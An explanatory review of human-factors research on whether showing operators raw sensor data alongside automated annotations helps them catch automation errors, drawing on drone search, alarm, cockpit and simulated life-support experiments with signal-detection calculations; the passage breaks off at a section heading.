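# Showing raw sensor data alongside automated annotations: effects on operators' detection of automation errors

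## What the operator sees and how the automation can be wrong

An emergency team searching for a missing hiker can fly a drone over a hillside and have one person review the video. A detector, a program trained on labelled pictures to recognize people from above, processes every frame. It draws a box around anything that resembles a person and prints a confidence value beside the box. Detectors make many mistakes, so in the search set-up of *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025), a human operator must approve each suspected target.

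That screen shows two kinds of information. The picture is the raw data, the least processed record available to the operator. The box and its confidence value are annotations, which are anything the automation adds, such as a label, a highlight, an alarm or a diagnosis. An annotation on top of the raw image is an overlay, and one that indicates where to look or what is there is a cue. Many other jobs involve the same two kinds of information. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) gives the examples of a monitoring alarm based on a patient's pulse and blood pressure, a collision warning based on the positions of vehicles, and a spell-checker applied to the text of a document. Psychologists and engineers have studied operators in this position since the early 1990s, at first mostly in simulated cockpits. One practical question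 is whether access to the raw data helps operators catch the automation's errors.

Sensor data can be more or less raw. By the time a frame reaches the screen, the camera has corrected its colours and compressed it. Some systems remove much more. *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (Venkat and Anjali, 2026) describes a drone with a narrow radio link whose on-board computer picks the 16 highest-scoring places in a frame and transmits only those, as small JPEG crops, to a second model on the ground. An operator who received these crops instead of the video would see real pixels but could not find a person whom the on-board detector had ranked below the top 16, because the detector had already chosen what to send.

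### Kinds of error, and what would reveal them

A miss is a real target or fault that the automation does not mark. The evidence of a missed person is in an unmarked part of the picture, and nothing on the screen directs the operator there. In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) degraded aerial search photographs in nine ways and ran three detectors on them. At an exposure loss of about 4.5 stops, which they describe as dim dusk rather than darkness, all three detectors found nobody. On 300 real drone images from night flights, 2 of 759 people were detected. The detections that remained after degradation were mostly still on the person, so the usual failure was a missing box, and a frame without boxes looks the same whether the hillside is empty or the detector has failed. The work is a preprint by two high-school authors and tests only detectors, so it does not show how many of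 those people an operator would have spotted in the same dark frames.

A false alarm is a mark or alert where there is no target, so the operator at least knows where to look. If the detector has boxed a rock, the operator can see the mistake in the image, provided the box contains enough pixels to tell a rock from a person. From 100 metres up, a person covers only a few pixels. Venkat and Anjali describe a case in which Manzini and Murphy ran a detector with good benchmark scores on 18,759 frames from the search for a missing woman, Patricia Wu-Murad. The detector marked bushes, rocks and branches as people, missed members of the search team, and produced no useful lead.

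A miscue combines these two errors, because the mark is in the wrong place and the image contains a target elsewhere. To correct it, the operator has to see both that the box is empty and that somebody is lying outside it. An operator who rejects the box and moves on to the next frame has caught the false mark but missed the person, which is the more important part of the error.

Labels can be wrong even when the box is in the right place. A detector may mark one of the searchers as the person they are looking for, or an alarm may correctly report a fault in a plant but identify the wrong pump. To catch these errors, operators need to notice details such as clothing or the pattern across several gauges, and know the domain well enough to interpret them.

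The remaining kind of error is an overlay that is accurate for another place or an earlier time. After a hurricane, for instance, damage assessors lay existing building outlines over new drone imagery, and the outlines often don't line up with the roofs. *Non-Uniform Spatial Alignment Errors in sUAS Imagery From Wide-Area Disasters* (2024) measured the misalignment of 21,619 outlines on 51 stitched drone maps from nine disasters in the United States. *CRASAR-U-DROIDs* (2024) lists causes including satellite images, noise in the drone's GPS and distortion from stitching the photographs together. An operator can see the error in the raw image when an outline cuts across a street, but the offset varies from place to place, so no single correction works everywhere. Delay causes a similar error in video, where a box stays where a person stood two seconds ago. In the current frame this looks exactly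 like a false alarm, and the operator would need a time stamp or the earlier frames to tell the difference.

Raw data don't reveal some errors. If a broken sensor feeds both the gauge and the alarm, the two agree but are both wrong. Experimenters usually rule this out by telling participants that the raw data are always accurate, but few real operators have that guarantee.

### How much an alert is worth

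Two rates describe a detector with a yes-or-no output. The hit rate is the share of real targets that it marks, and the false-alarm rate is the share of non-targets that it marks. (Computer-vision papers call the hit rate "recall".) Neither rate answers the operator's own question, which is how likely this particular box is to be right. For that one needs the positive predictive value, or PPV, the share of alerts that are correct. Its counterpart, the negative predictive value or NPV, is the share of silences that are correct. Both depend on the base rate, the proportion of cases that contain a target in the first place. With base rate p, hit rate H and false-alarm rate F:

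PPV = pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]

NPV = (1 − p)(1 − F) / [(1 − p)(1 − F) + p(1 − H)]

Suppose a detector with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5% processes 10,000 frames, 5% of which contain a person.

| | Person in frame | No person in frame | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector marks the frame | 450 | 475 | 925 |
| Detector stays silent | 50 | 9,025 | 9,075 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

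The PPV is 450/925, or about 0.49, and the NPV is 9,025/9,075, or about 0.99. So a detector that most people would call good is wrong in slightly more than half of its alerts, but is almost always right when it gives no alert. If half of the frames contained a person, the same detector would have a PPV of 0.95 and an NPV of 0.90.

Low base rates are normal in the field. Most images from the flights in *Experimental validation of UAV search and detection system in real wilderness environment* (2025) contained nobody. Drone researchers often count false alarms per frame, since a frame has no fixed number of non-targets, but a low base rate still raises the share of alarms that are false. At locations held out from training, the best combination of models in Venkat and Anjali's main comparison found 53.7% of the people and produced 0.64 false detections per frame. Their test frames contained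 about two people each. If those rates carried over to a search in which one frame in a hundred held a single person, the operator would see roughly 120 false boxes for every correct one.

A designer can trade one kind of error for the other. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics of yes-or-no judgements under uncertainty, separates two properties here. Sensitivity, written d', measures how well an observer or a system tells targets from non-targets, whatever its readiness to say yes. The criterion is how much evidence it demands before a yes. On the usual assumption that the evidence follows normal curves of equal spread, d' = z(H) − z(F), where z converts a proportion into standard deviations. The detector in the table has a d' of about 2.9. (Medical papers use "sensitivity" for the hit rate alone, which causes endless confusion.)

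Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, tested student pilots with a collision alert at two settings that traded misses against false alarms. With a neutral threshold, the alert caught 36 of 46 conflicts and sounded for 10 of 34 harmless aircraft. With a lower threshold, it caught 42 conflicts and sounded for 16 harmless aircraft. Its d' barely changed, from 1.33 to about 1.4 by the formula above, and it made 20 errors in 80 at both settings, but the lower threshold produced six fewer misses and six more false alarms. This difference matters to the operator because a false alarm draws attention to the evidence that can disprove it, while a miss gives no such cue. More than half of the aircraft in this experiment were threats, and people who meet threats that often learn to expect different things from alerts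 than people who meet one a month.

### Automation bias and complacency

Operators who rely on automation can make a commission error, which is following an output that is wrong, or an omission error, which is failing to act because the automation gave no alert. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, psychologists who studied these errors with NASA in the 1990s, grouped both under the name automation bias, the tendency to let an automated output replace one's own examination of the evidence. In 1998 they described the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

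*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes an early study by Mosier and colleagues in which pilots faced a simulated engine fire. An automated checklist wrongly advised shutting down the engine that was not burning. Three quarters of the pilots using it did so, even though their own instruments contradicted the advice, compared with a quarter of those using a traditional checklist.

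As Jovchevski and colleagues read the concept, automation bias requires contradicting evidence. A pilot who follows a wrong instruction with no evidence against it has made a mistake, but has not shown automation bias. Policy writers now use the term more loosely. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines it as the tendency to over-rely on an automated system, which could describe someone who had no other information. The older, narrower definition is more useful for a study of raw data because it requires that data to be available.

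Complacency, which is related to automation bias, means checking an automated system less than its error rate warrants. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments on both and tried to explain them through attention. They found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not eliminate it. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera that found automation bias in people with only one task as well as in those with several. The people with one task included clinicians reading X-rays and heart traces.

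Alberdi and colleagues note that researchers disagree about what "complacency" is and how to measure it, and cite the psychologist Neville Moray's objection that the term blames operators for what are often defects of the tool. The definition is at least useful in that applying it requires saying how much checking would have been enough, though this is awkward because the answer depends on the task. In the worked example, an operator who inspected every silent frame would go through about 180 of them for each missed person. That may be well worth doing in a search for a dying hiker, but it would be absurd in a warehouse stock count, where an operator who skipped those frames could not reasonably be called complacent.

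### Four steps to a caught error

"The operator failed to catch the error" can describe quite different events. A simple product keeps them apart:

chance of catching an error = P(the error is visible in the raw data) × P(the operator looks, given that it is visible) × P(the operator notices the conflict, given a look) × P(the operator overrules the system, given that he or she noticed)

This breakdown keeps track of the steps and doesn't try to explain how operators think. Each probability is conditional on all the steps before it, so the product is exact for any one group of operators and errors. For the same reason, multiplying a looking rate from one experiment by an overruling rate from another can't be expected to give a meaningful answer.

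Suppose the four values are 0.9, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 (invented numbers). The operator then catches about 32% of errors. A better camera that makes every error visible raises this to 36%, while a change of layout or workload that gets the operator to look nine times in ten raises it to 58%. Most of the argument about raw data is about which step is weakest, and that may differ between kinds of error. A false alarm directs the operator to the place where the raw data contradict it, but after a miss the operator has to search without a prompt.

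The steps also clarify some of the terminology. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, in which people follow the system without looking at the evidence, from strong automation bias, in which they know of the contrary evidence but do not overrule the system. People may also fixate on or open the contradicting data without taking in what it shows. This is usually called looking without seeing, and it falls between the two forms without fitting either well.

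Alberdi and colleagues, who studied computer prompts in breast-cancer screening, add a complication at the last step. A reader may search properly and find a faintly suspicious area, but notice that the computer has not marked it and so demand stronger evidence than usual before recalling the patient. The researchers found such harmful effects even among readers who said they mistrusted the tool, so complacency is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

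The product does not count the correct alerts that operators reject, and a fair test has to. An operator who rejects every alert will catch every false alarm without looking at anything, but will also reject every correct alert. A study therefore needs to report both how many errors operators caught and how often the same operators overruled the system when it was right.

### Three comparisons that answer different questions

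One design compares people who see raw data and annotations with people who see only annotations. In a drone study, one group would get video with boxes and the other a list of alerts with map coordinates. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek's alarm experiments use this design, which is the only one that measures what the raw data add. Without raw data, people cannot tell correct alerts from false ones if all alerts look alike, so their most sensible policy is to treat every alert the same way.

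Comparing raw data plus annotations with raw data alone shows how annotations affect operators who can already see the evidence. In *Automation*, a final report to NASA, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simulated aircraft while watching four gauges and a map. Half of them also had an automated aid, and they knew that it was fallible and that the gauges and map were always accurate. Over 100 events, students with the aid averaged 88.67 correct responses, compared with 83.68 for those without it. But on the six events that the aid failed to announce, its users missed an average of 2.44, while students without it missed 0.18. Its users also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, even though the correct readings were on the same screen throughout.

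Skitka showed that adding an aid can make people worse at using raw data they already have. This is a serious finding about aids, but it is weak evidence about the value of the data. The experiment cannot show that the gauges were useless, because no group had the aid without them. Such a group would have had no way to detect the six unannounced events and no evidence against the six wrong instructions.

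Finally, both groups can have both kinds of information, with the raw data permanently on display for one and behind a click for the other. This tests how ease of access affects operators, mainly whether they look at the raw data at all. The experimenter can log each click, but needs an eye-tracker to know whether anyone looked at a permanent display. The effort of requesting the data may also change why people make errors. Jovchevski and colleagues report Skitka's view that when the relevant data are easy to reach, belief in the computer's superiority strongly predicts who follows bad advice, and that when the data are harder to obtain, vigilance and effort matter more. If that is right, results from a permanent display may not apply when operators have to open the raw data first.

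## What raw data adds to the operator's decision

### The limit for an operator who sees only alerts

Suppose the drone operator gets no video, only a list of alerts with map coordinates, and all the alerts look alike. The operator can send a team to every location, to none, or to some share q of them. Whichever alerts the operator picks will contain the same mix of correct and false ones as those left over. The expected proportion of right decisions is

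accuracy on alerts = q × PPV + (1 − q) × (1 − PPV)

where PPV is the share of alerts that are correct. The formula is a straight line in q, so its highest point lies at one end. If PPV is above one half, the operator does best by accepting every alert, and if it is below one half, by rejecting every alert. The best expected accuracy is therefore the larger of PPV and 1 − PPV, and no amount of care or experience can raise it. Mixing the two policies makes matters worse. With a PPV of 0.7, accepting 70% of the alerts sounds sensible, but it gives 58% right decisions where accepting all of them gives 70%.

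If one error is worse than the other, the switching point moves, but the best policy is still a fixed rule that a machine could apply. For example, if ignoring a correct alert is 50 times as bad as making a wasted trip, the operator should accept every alert as long as PPV is above about 0.02. To do better than this rule, the operator needs information that distinguishes one alert from another, such as a graded alert with a likelihood, or access to the raw data.

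People without that access often fail to reach even the fixed rule. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments with 256 participants in total. The first measured how people respond to alarms they cannot verify. In it, 56 students worked in a simulated chemical plant, where about six containers a minute passed a control station. An automatic system showed a green light for a good product and a red light for a faulty one. The student could click "rework" or let the container pass, while also doing mental arithmetic to order chemicals. Each right decision on a container earned two points, and each wrong one lost two.

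For every student, the system detected 80% of faulty containers and raised a false alarm on 40% of good ones. Only the proportion of faulty containers differed between groups, from 5% to 81%, which produced PPVs of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The students practised on 100 containers with feedback, and the experimenters then told them the system's actual record, so not knowing the PPV can't explain the results.

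At PPVs of 0.7 and 0.9, 16 of 21 students accepted nearly every alarm, as the fixed rule recommends. Of the 35 students at PPVs of 0.5 and below, 16 ignored more than 90% of alarms, 16 accepted some and ignored others, and 3 accepted nearly all of them. In the 0.3 group, the students who accepted some and ignored others accepted 47% of alarms on average. By the formula above, they should have made the right decision about 51% of the time, compared with 70% if they had ignored every alarm.

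In this experiment, ignoring alarms after many false ones earned the most points, although engineers usually treat this habit, known as the cry-wolf effect, as a failure of the operator. Manzey and colleagues accept that it was rational under the experiment's scoring, though not safe. They recommend binding orders for operators to respond to every alarm when a miss is far more serious than a false alarm and nobody can verify the alarm. Pilots already have such orders for collision-avoidance alerts.

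### Two observers of one scene

When the video is on the screen, the operator becomes a second observer who can combine their own judgement with the detector's. Signal detection theory gives the best performance that combining the two can achieve.

Suppose that each image leaves the operator with an impression of how much it looks like a target, and gives the aid a score of the same kind. Scale both so that their random variation has a standard deviation of 1. The average impression for target images then exceeds the average for other images by d'h, the operator's sensitivity, and the aid's average score does so by d'a. Now add the impression and the score, with weights wh and wa. The averages of the sum lie wh × d'h + wa × d'a apart. If the two observers' errors are independent, the standard deviation of the sum is √(wh² + wa²). The ratio of the gap to the standard deviation is the team's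 sensitivity, and it is largest when each weight is proportional to that observer's own d'. This gives

team d' = √(d'h² + d'a²)

An operator with a d' of 1.5 and an aid with a d' of 2 can together reach 2.5. If half the images contain targets and neither is biased towards answering yes or no, the operator alone is right 77% of the time, the aid alone 84% and the two together 89%. So an operator who is less accurate than the aid can still make the combined decision more accurate than the aid's alone.

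The gain depends heavily on the independence of the errors. If the random parts of the impression and the score have a correlation of ρ, the best possible team sensitivity follows from

d'² = (d'h² + d'a² − 2ρd'hd'a) / (1 − ρ²)

With ρ = 0.5, the same operator and aid reach only about 2.08, or 85% right, barely better than the aid by itself. At ρ = 0.75 the operator adds nothing at all. In general this happens when ρ equals the weaker observer's d' divided by the stronger one's. (Beyond that point the formula rises again, but only because the ideal observer would start subtracting the operator's impression to cancel the noise that both share. No real team is going to do that.)

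Operators and detectors that work from the same picture can make correlated errors, because dusk, fog and motion blur remove the same detail for both. A log shaped like a person lying down may also fool both. In the underexposed photographs where Vinaykumar and Kamasani's detectors found nobody, an operator might also see an empty hillside, and their agreement would be very little evidence that nobody was there. Raw data should help more when the operator has something the detector lacked, such as a second sensor, the preceding minute of video, or the knowledge that a search team is working in the valley.

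### Why a yes-or-no mark is worth less

The formulas so far assume that the aid reports a graded score. Many aids show only a mark or nothing, so a score that just reached the threshold looks the same as one far above it. The operator can then no longer weight the aid's evidence image by image, and can only change the criterion, the amount of evidence required before saying yes, depending on whether there is a mark. Robinson and Sorkin proposed this "contingent criterion" model in 1985.

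*Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, a supplement to a psychology article, gives the calculation for when misses and false alarms are equally bad. After a mark, the operator should report a target if the image is at least β times as likely to come from a target as from a non-target, with β = (1 − PPV)/PPV. After a silence, the same rule applies with β = NPV/(1 − NPV), where NPV is the share of silences that are correct. Dividing the natural logarithm of β by d'h converts β into a distance from the neutral point, which is halfway between the average target image and the average non-target image.

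For the same pair, with targets in half the images and a neutral aid, PPV and NPV are both 0.84. The operator's criterion should therefore lie 1.11 standard deviations below the neutral point when the aid marks an image and 1.11 above it when it doesn't. The average empty image lies only 0.75 below the neutral point, so the operator should reject a mark only when the image looks emptier than an average empty image. This is a much more deferential policy than most people would guess. The team's d' is about 2.27, or 2.31 by Meyer and Kuchar's approximation, which is also in the supplement. Either way, the team loses roughly half of what the operator could have added to the aid's d' of 2 because the aid gives only a yes or no.

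The ideal operator in this example examines every image and weighs the evidence perfectly, yet rejects only 36% of the false marks, along with 3% of the correct ones. Anyone who grades operators by the share of errors they catch should compare that share with the ideal operator's, because no operator can catch every error when the image is hard to read.

When targets are rare, the operator's best criterion depends heavily on whether the detector drew a box. The hiker detector worked through earlier had a PPV of 0.49, so when it drew a box, the operator should start out neutral and judge from the image. When it drew no box, the odds against a person being in the frame were about 180 to 1, and an operator with a d' of 1.5 should require evidence about 3.5 standard deviations above neutral before reporting one. Such an operator would hardly ever report a person the detector missed. The criterion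 should be lower if a miss is worse than a false report, because β shrinks in proportion to how much worse it is. If a missed hiker counts 180 times as much as a false report, the criterion for frames without a box returns to neutral.

### How close people come to the ideal

Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, tested people against these ideals in three experiments with 113 participants. Each trial showed a square of random orange and blue dots, 52% of one colour on average, and participants judged which colour was more common. They first saw the answer from an aid that was right 93% of the time (a d' of 3). In the first and third experiments, the answer included a number for the strength of the aid's evidence, such as "Orange 2.14". A random-number generator produced the aid's errors, so they were independent of the dot pattern.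 This independence, along with feedback after every trial, made the conditions unusually good for combining two judgements.

The aid raised participants' accuracy from about 84% of trials to about 90%, but the aid alone was right on 93%. Participants' d' was about 2 without the aid. With the aid, it was about 1.0 below the ideal for graded evidence in the experiments with graded reports. Across all three experiments, it was 0.69 below the ideal for yes-or-no marks. It was also 0.29 below what participants would have achieved if the better of the two, person or aid, had made every decision, which for a typical participant meant copying the aid.

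Showing the strength numbers made no detectable difference. Aided d' rose by 0.48 and 0.58 in the experiments that showed them, and by 0.55 in the one that did not. Participants seem to have ignored the numbers, although a crude rule such as "defer to the aid when the number is high" would have helped.

The participants shifted their criterion in the right direction after the aid's verdict, but only by 0.54 and 0.60 standard deviations, about half the best shift of 1.19. Suppose an operator with an unaided d' of 2 reviews 1,000 marks, of which 930 are correct. With the criterion that these participants used after a mark, the operator would reject about 47 of the 70 false marks but also about 58 correct ones, and make about 920 right decisions. With the best criterion, the operator would reject only 30 false marks and 13 correct ones, and make about 946 right decisions. Accepting every mark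 would give 930, so an operator who catches two thirds of the aid's errors can still make fewer right decisions than one who catches none.

Bartlett and McCarley could not determine how their participants reached their decisions. A model in which people shift their decision criterion too little in response to the aid fitted the data about as well as one in which they resolve disagreements with the aid at random, each giving way at their own fixed rate. They favour the criterion account, partly because the random model required people's rates of giving way to be spread evenly from never to always. The difference matters for raw data because, if the criterion account is right, people override the aid mostly when the image looks clear to them, and a better image should make their overrides more accurate. If they resolve disagreements at random, they are just as likely to override the aid on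 a faint impression as on a clear one.

A similar shortfall appeared in a harder visual task. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance in an Aided Visual Scanning Task*, showed 60 students a blurred grid of nine digits for two seconds and asked whether it contained a 3. A red or green cue came before the image. The students worked without cues in two blocks and with them in two others:

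| | Weaker cues | Stronger cues |
|---|---|---|
| d' of the cue alone | 1.93 | 3.03 |
| Students without cues, first and third blocks | 0.98, 1.41 | 0.88, 1.18 |
| Students with cues, second and fourth blocks | 1.64, 1.46 | 2.05, 2.39 |

Students who saw both the image and the cue always performed worse than the cue alone. With the weaker cues, practised students did no better than they had immediately before without cues.

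*Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* also reports a shortfall from the ideal, so the shortfall is not confined to tasks with dots and digits. Its size depends on the quality of the aid. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley gave people aids that were right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time, and the two better aids improved their discrimination. Bartlett points out in a doctoral thesis, *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (2018), that people came closer to the ideal as the aid got worse, but only because the ideal way to use a nearly worthless aid is to ignore it, and people who rely mainly on their own eyes are already close to doing that.

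In the experiments that report how people scored without the aid, the aid outperformed them and the images were hard to read. Raw data is least promising under those conditions. It is more promising when the detector draws a box around what is plainly a rock, because the operator's sensitivity is then far higher than the detector's.

### When a check settles the question

In the other three experiments by Manzey and colleagues, by contrast, the raw data was never wrong. The plant and the alarm system stayed the same, but the students could now open a picture of the heat distribution in a container. They clicked a "check" button, picked the container from a list and waited two seconds for the picture. The whole check took about eight seconds, during which they could not order chemicals. If they did nothing for five seconds after an alarm, the container passed.

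Eighty students took part in the first of these experiments, 16 at each PPV. The percentages of right decisions on alarms can be set beside the fixed rule for the four groups where Manzey and colleagues give exact figures:

| PPV | Best fixed rule without raw data | Students with access to raw data | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 98% | +8 points |
| 0.3 | 70% | 95% | +25 points |
| 0.7 | 70% | 82% | +12 points |
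| 0.9 | 90% | 87% | −3 points |

With access to the raw data, students performed well above the limit at the three lowest PPVs. The gain was largest at a PPV of 0.3, where alarms were quite uncertain and students checked nearly all of them. Ignoring alarms was common among students without access but very rare among those with it. No student with access at a PPV of 0.1 or 0.3 ignored 90% or more of the alarms.

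The students in the last row had a perfect source of information but still did slightly worse than someone who accepted every alarm without looking. They accepted most alarms directly, which is right nine times in ten, and checking always gave the right answer, so neither choice could bring the average below 90%. They must have lost accuracy on alarms they didn't respond to. Some may have been busy with an order or still finishing a check when the five seconds ran out, though this is a guess.

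A PPV of 0.1 and a PPV of 0.9 leave the same uncertainty about a single alarm, and the scoring penalized both kinds of error equally. Yet students checked almost every alarm at 0.1 and far fewer at 0.9. They accepted a 10% risk of reworking a good container but not a 10% risk of passing a faulty one. Manzey and colleagues call the behaviour at low PPVs "over-checking", and a rough calculation from their figures supports the term. At 0.1, checking an alarm instead of ignoring it raised the expected score by 0.4 points. But each check took eight seconds, enough time to earn a little over one point by filling chemical orders at the rate of students without access. Across the three lower PPVs, students with access completed about 61 orders a block, compared with about 75 for those without it. On points alone, checking was a net loss at 0.1, about break-even at 0.3 and a net gain at 0.5. In a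 real plant, where a missed fault could be a disaster, the same behaviour would look prudent.

Students may have picked up that attitude from the cover story. Wiczorek and Meyer (2016), in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, tested this with 72 students and the same kind of blurred digits. The image vanished after one second, and the student could give up two points to see it for three more seconds. A right answer earned ten points and a wrong one lost ten, so a second look raised the expected score if it increased the chance of being right by more than ten percentage points. Half the students were told they were screening for cancer, and the other half that they were sorting two types of tissue. The cancer story led to more re-checks, although the points were identical. The increase came mainly from students whose system was prone to false alarms. In both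 versions, students re-checked "no target" verdicts more often than "target" verdicts, even when both were equally reliable. One of the two "tissues" still contained the digit 3, so the tissue story did not fully remove the idea of a target, and the comparison probably understates how much a task's description can affect re-checking.

Manzey and colleagues next lengthened the check from eight seconds to about 14 by having 60 new students inspect pressure as well as temperature. Checking fell slightly, mostly after green lights, but the pattern across PPVs hardly changed. Checking was still the most common response to alarms at every PPV from 0.1 to 0.7, and only three of the 60 students ignored more than 80% of alarms.

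Added workload had a larger effect. In the last experiment, another 60 students had a third task, a coolant exchange that took at least 40 seconds. Students at a PPV of 0.1 now ignored most alarms, and three of the 12 ignored more than 90%. Those at 0.7 and 0.9 mostly accepted alarms without checking them. Checking remained the main response only at 0.3 and 0.5, where it was most useful. When 93% of green lights were correct, students with two tasks had checked about 40% of them, while students with three tasks checked about 9%. Manzey and colleagues interpret these changes as a partly more rational use of time, which is fair for alarms at extreme PPVs. However, checking fewer green lights also meant looking less often for faults that the system had missed.

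Earlier studies of alarms had similar results. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2005 experiment by Ernesto Bustamante in which alarms had a PPV of only 0.18, and participants were better at telling true alarms from false ones when they could see evidence of an alarm's validity. They also cite a 2003 review by James Bliss of his own experiments, in which 0 to 12% of participants responded to all alarms or to none when they had such evidence, compared with up to 52% when they didn't. Bliss's review covered only PPVs from 0.50 to 0.75, while Manzey and colleagues included the lower values that are common in the field.

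The percentages in the table may not reflect the value of raw data in general. Manzey and colleagues randomly assigned students to a PPV, but not to having or lacking access to raw data. Access differed between experiments, and so did the maximum bonus (15 euros with access, eight without). Comparing the students with the fixed rule avoids this problem because the rule is a mathematical limit, not another group of people. The raw data appeared only on request, so the results provide little evidence about a permanent display. Responding to an alarm also took only a couple of clicks, whereas shutting down a real process takes much more work. That ease may have made direct acceptance too attractive at high PPVs.

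The validity of the raw data matters most. In these experiments, every error was visible in the raw data, and anyone who looked noticed and overruled it almost automatically. Of the four steps to a caught error, the experiments therefore measure whether operators look. Bartlett and McCarley's participants had the image in front of them on every trial but had difficulty judging how much to believe it. Most real images fall somewhere between these two cases. Suppose an operator reads the raw data correctly 85% of the time, whether or not the alert is right, and always acts on that reading. The operator will be right more often than the fixed rule at a PPV of 0.7, where the rule is right 70% of the time, but less often at 0.9. Checking imperfect raw data can therefore make decisions worse if the operator lets it replace the alert instead of combining the two.

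### Information about when to trust the advice

An operator may also be able to stop relying on the fixed rule without seeing the sensor data, if the display shows the conditions under which the automation tends to be wrong. Rovira, Cross and colleagues (2014), in *Displaying Contextual Information Reduces the Costs of Imperfect Decision Automation*, studied this with 17 participants who had to redirect intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance assets at short notice. The participants planned new routes by hand, with automated recommendations, or with recommendations plus contextual information about the mission factors that affected how reliable a recommendation was. The automation was right on 80% of trials. The experimenters measured surveillance coverage and replanning time under low and high task demand.

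Participants achieved better coverage with the automation than by hand when it was right, but their performance suffered when it was wrong, and the contextual information removed only some of that loss. This benefit fits the argument about alerts that look alike, because a recommendation no longer looks like the other four out of five if the operator can see that it depends on a factor that has since changed. With only 17 participants, the size of the benefit is uncertain. Such a display also depends on its designers knowing in advance what makes the automation fail, whereas an operator who can see the raw data might notice a failure that nobody foresaw.

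## Whether operators check the raw data and what they take in

In the chemical-plant experiments, one heat picture was enough to show whether an alarm was right, but most diagnoses need more evidence. To find out whether low oxygen comes from a leaking valve or a broken sensor, an operator has to open several readings and compare them with each fault's pattern from memory. The operator can skip part of this check, or complete it and still not notice that the readings contradict the automation. Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology ran a series of experiments on a task that helps to distinguish these two failures.

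### A simulated life-support system

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) used AutoCAMS 2.0, a simulation of supervisory control, in which a person monitors an automated process and intervenes when needed. A student manages the air in a remote space capsule, where five subsystems keep oxygen, nitrogen, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within their target ranges until a fault occurs. The nine possible faults are all in the oxygen or nitrogen subsystem and include a blocked valve, a leaking valve and a defective sensor.

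When a fault occurs, a master alarm turns red and a counter shows the time since it began. An automated aid then displays a diagnosis. The student decides whether to believe it and sends a repair order. The repair takes 60 seconds, and the light turns green if the order was right. Otherwise, the light stays red and the student has to control the subsystem by hand until the right repair is complete. Meanwhile, the student must record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on a connection icon that appears about twice a minute.

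The raw data are tank levels, flow rates and a history graph for each subsystem. The student clicks on an item to see it for 10 seconds, so the computer can log every item the student opens. The researchers worked out beforehand which readings would confirm or refute each diagnosis. The simplest faults need two readings and the next group three or four. The hardest need two readings and two interventions in the system, because two possible faults cannot otherwise be told apart. A check is complete if the student takes all the necessary steps before sending the repair order.

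The log shows that a student opened a reading, but not whether the student looked at it at any point during the 10 seconds.

### Complete checks that failed

Fifty-six engineering students took part in the first experiment, in four groups of 14. One group diagnosed every fault by hand. The second had an aid that only gave a diagnosis, the third had one that also listed the actions to take, and the fourth had one that carried out the whole repair once the student confirmed it. After a day of training and some practice with their aid, the students worked through five 40-minute blocks. The aided groups had their aid in blocks two to four. The experimenters told these groups that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable and they should check every diagnosis. The aid then gave 18 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one at the end of the fourth block.

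Until then, the students' checking had looked good. They opened 93.5% of the necessary readings on average, and over time they sensibly stopped opening readings that were useful but not essential. The gaps were mostly in the harder checks, with students completing 97.6% of the necessary steps for the simplest faults and 91.1% for the hardest. Those whose aid would carry out the repair were the most likely to cut the hardest checks short, usually by opening the readings but leaving out the interventions.

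When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, 18 of the 42 aided students followed it. The type of aid made no detectable difference, with six, seven and five errors in the three groups. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly, so the evidence was available and readable. The comparison slightly favors the unaided students, who had diagnosed faults by hand for nearly four blocks, while the aided students had done so for only one. But in that one block the aided groups had diagnosed between 81% and 86% of faults correctly, whereas only 57% of the aided students diagnosed this fault correctly.

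Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, only seven had checked incompletely. The other 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong, but still sent the repair order it proposed. Students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened about as many of the necessary readings as those who rejected it. But students who caught the error spent much longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, while those who missed it spent the same time as usual.

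Manzey and colleagues infer that the students who caught the error had noticed something odd and studied it, while the others went through their usual checks without paying attention to the content. They compare this to inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice things they are looking straight at. If they are right, the students who caught the error took longer because they had noticed the conflict, so the finding gives little reason to think a rule such as "spend six seconds on each gauge" would help.

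A simpler explanation is that some of the 11 students read the gauges attentively but misunderstood them. Manzey and colleagues think this unlikely because the students were well trained and the readings clearly contradicted the aid. But they had got 14% to 19% of diagnoses wrong by hand in the first block, so their training had not made them reliable. The experiment could not settle this because nobody asked the students what they had seen.

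Even with these errors, students did better with the aid than without it. The aided students were right on nearly all of the first 18 diagnoses in the three aided blocks, and 57% of them were right on the 19th, where the aid was wrong, which makes about 98% overall. The group without an aid was right about 91% of the time. Accepting every diagnosis from the aid would have given 18 right answers out of 19, or 95%. Access to the raw data thus seems to have added about three percentage points, although this is a comparison with a calculated figure because no group worked without that access.

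### Asking people what they saw

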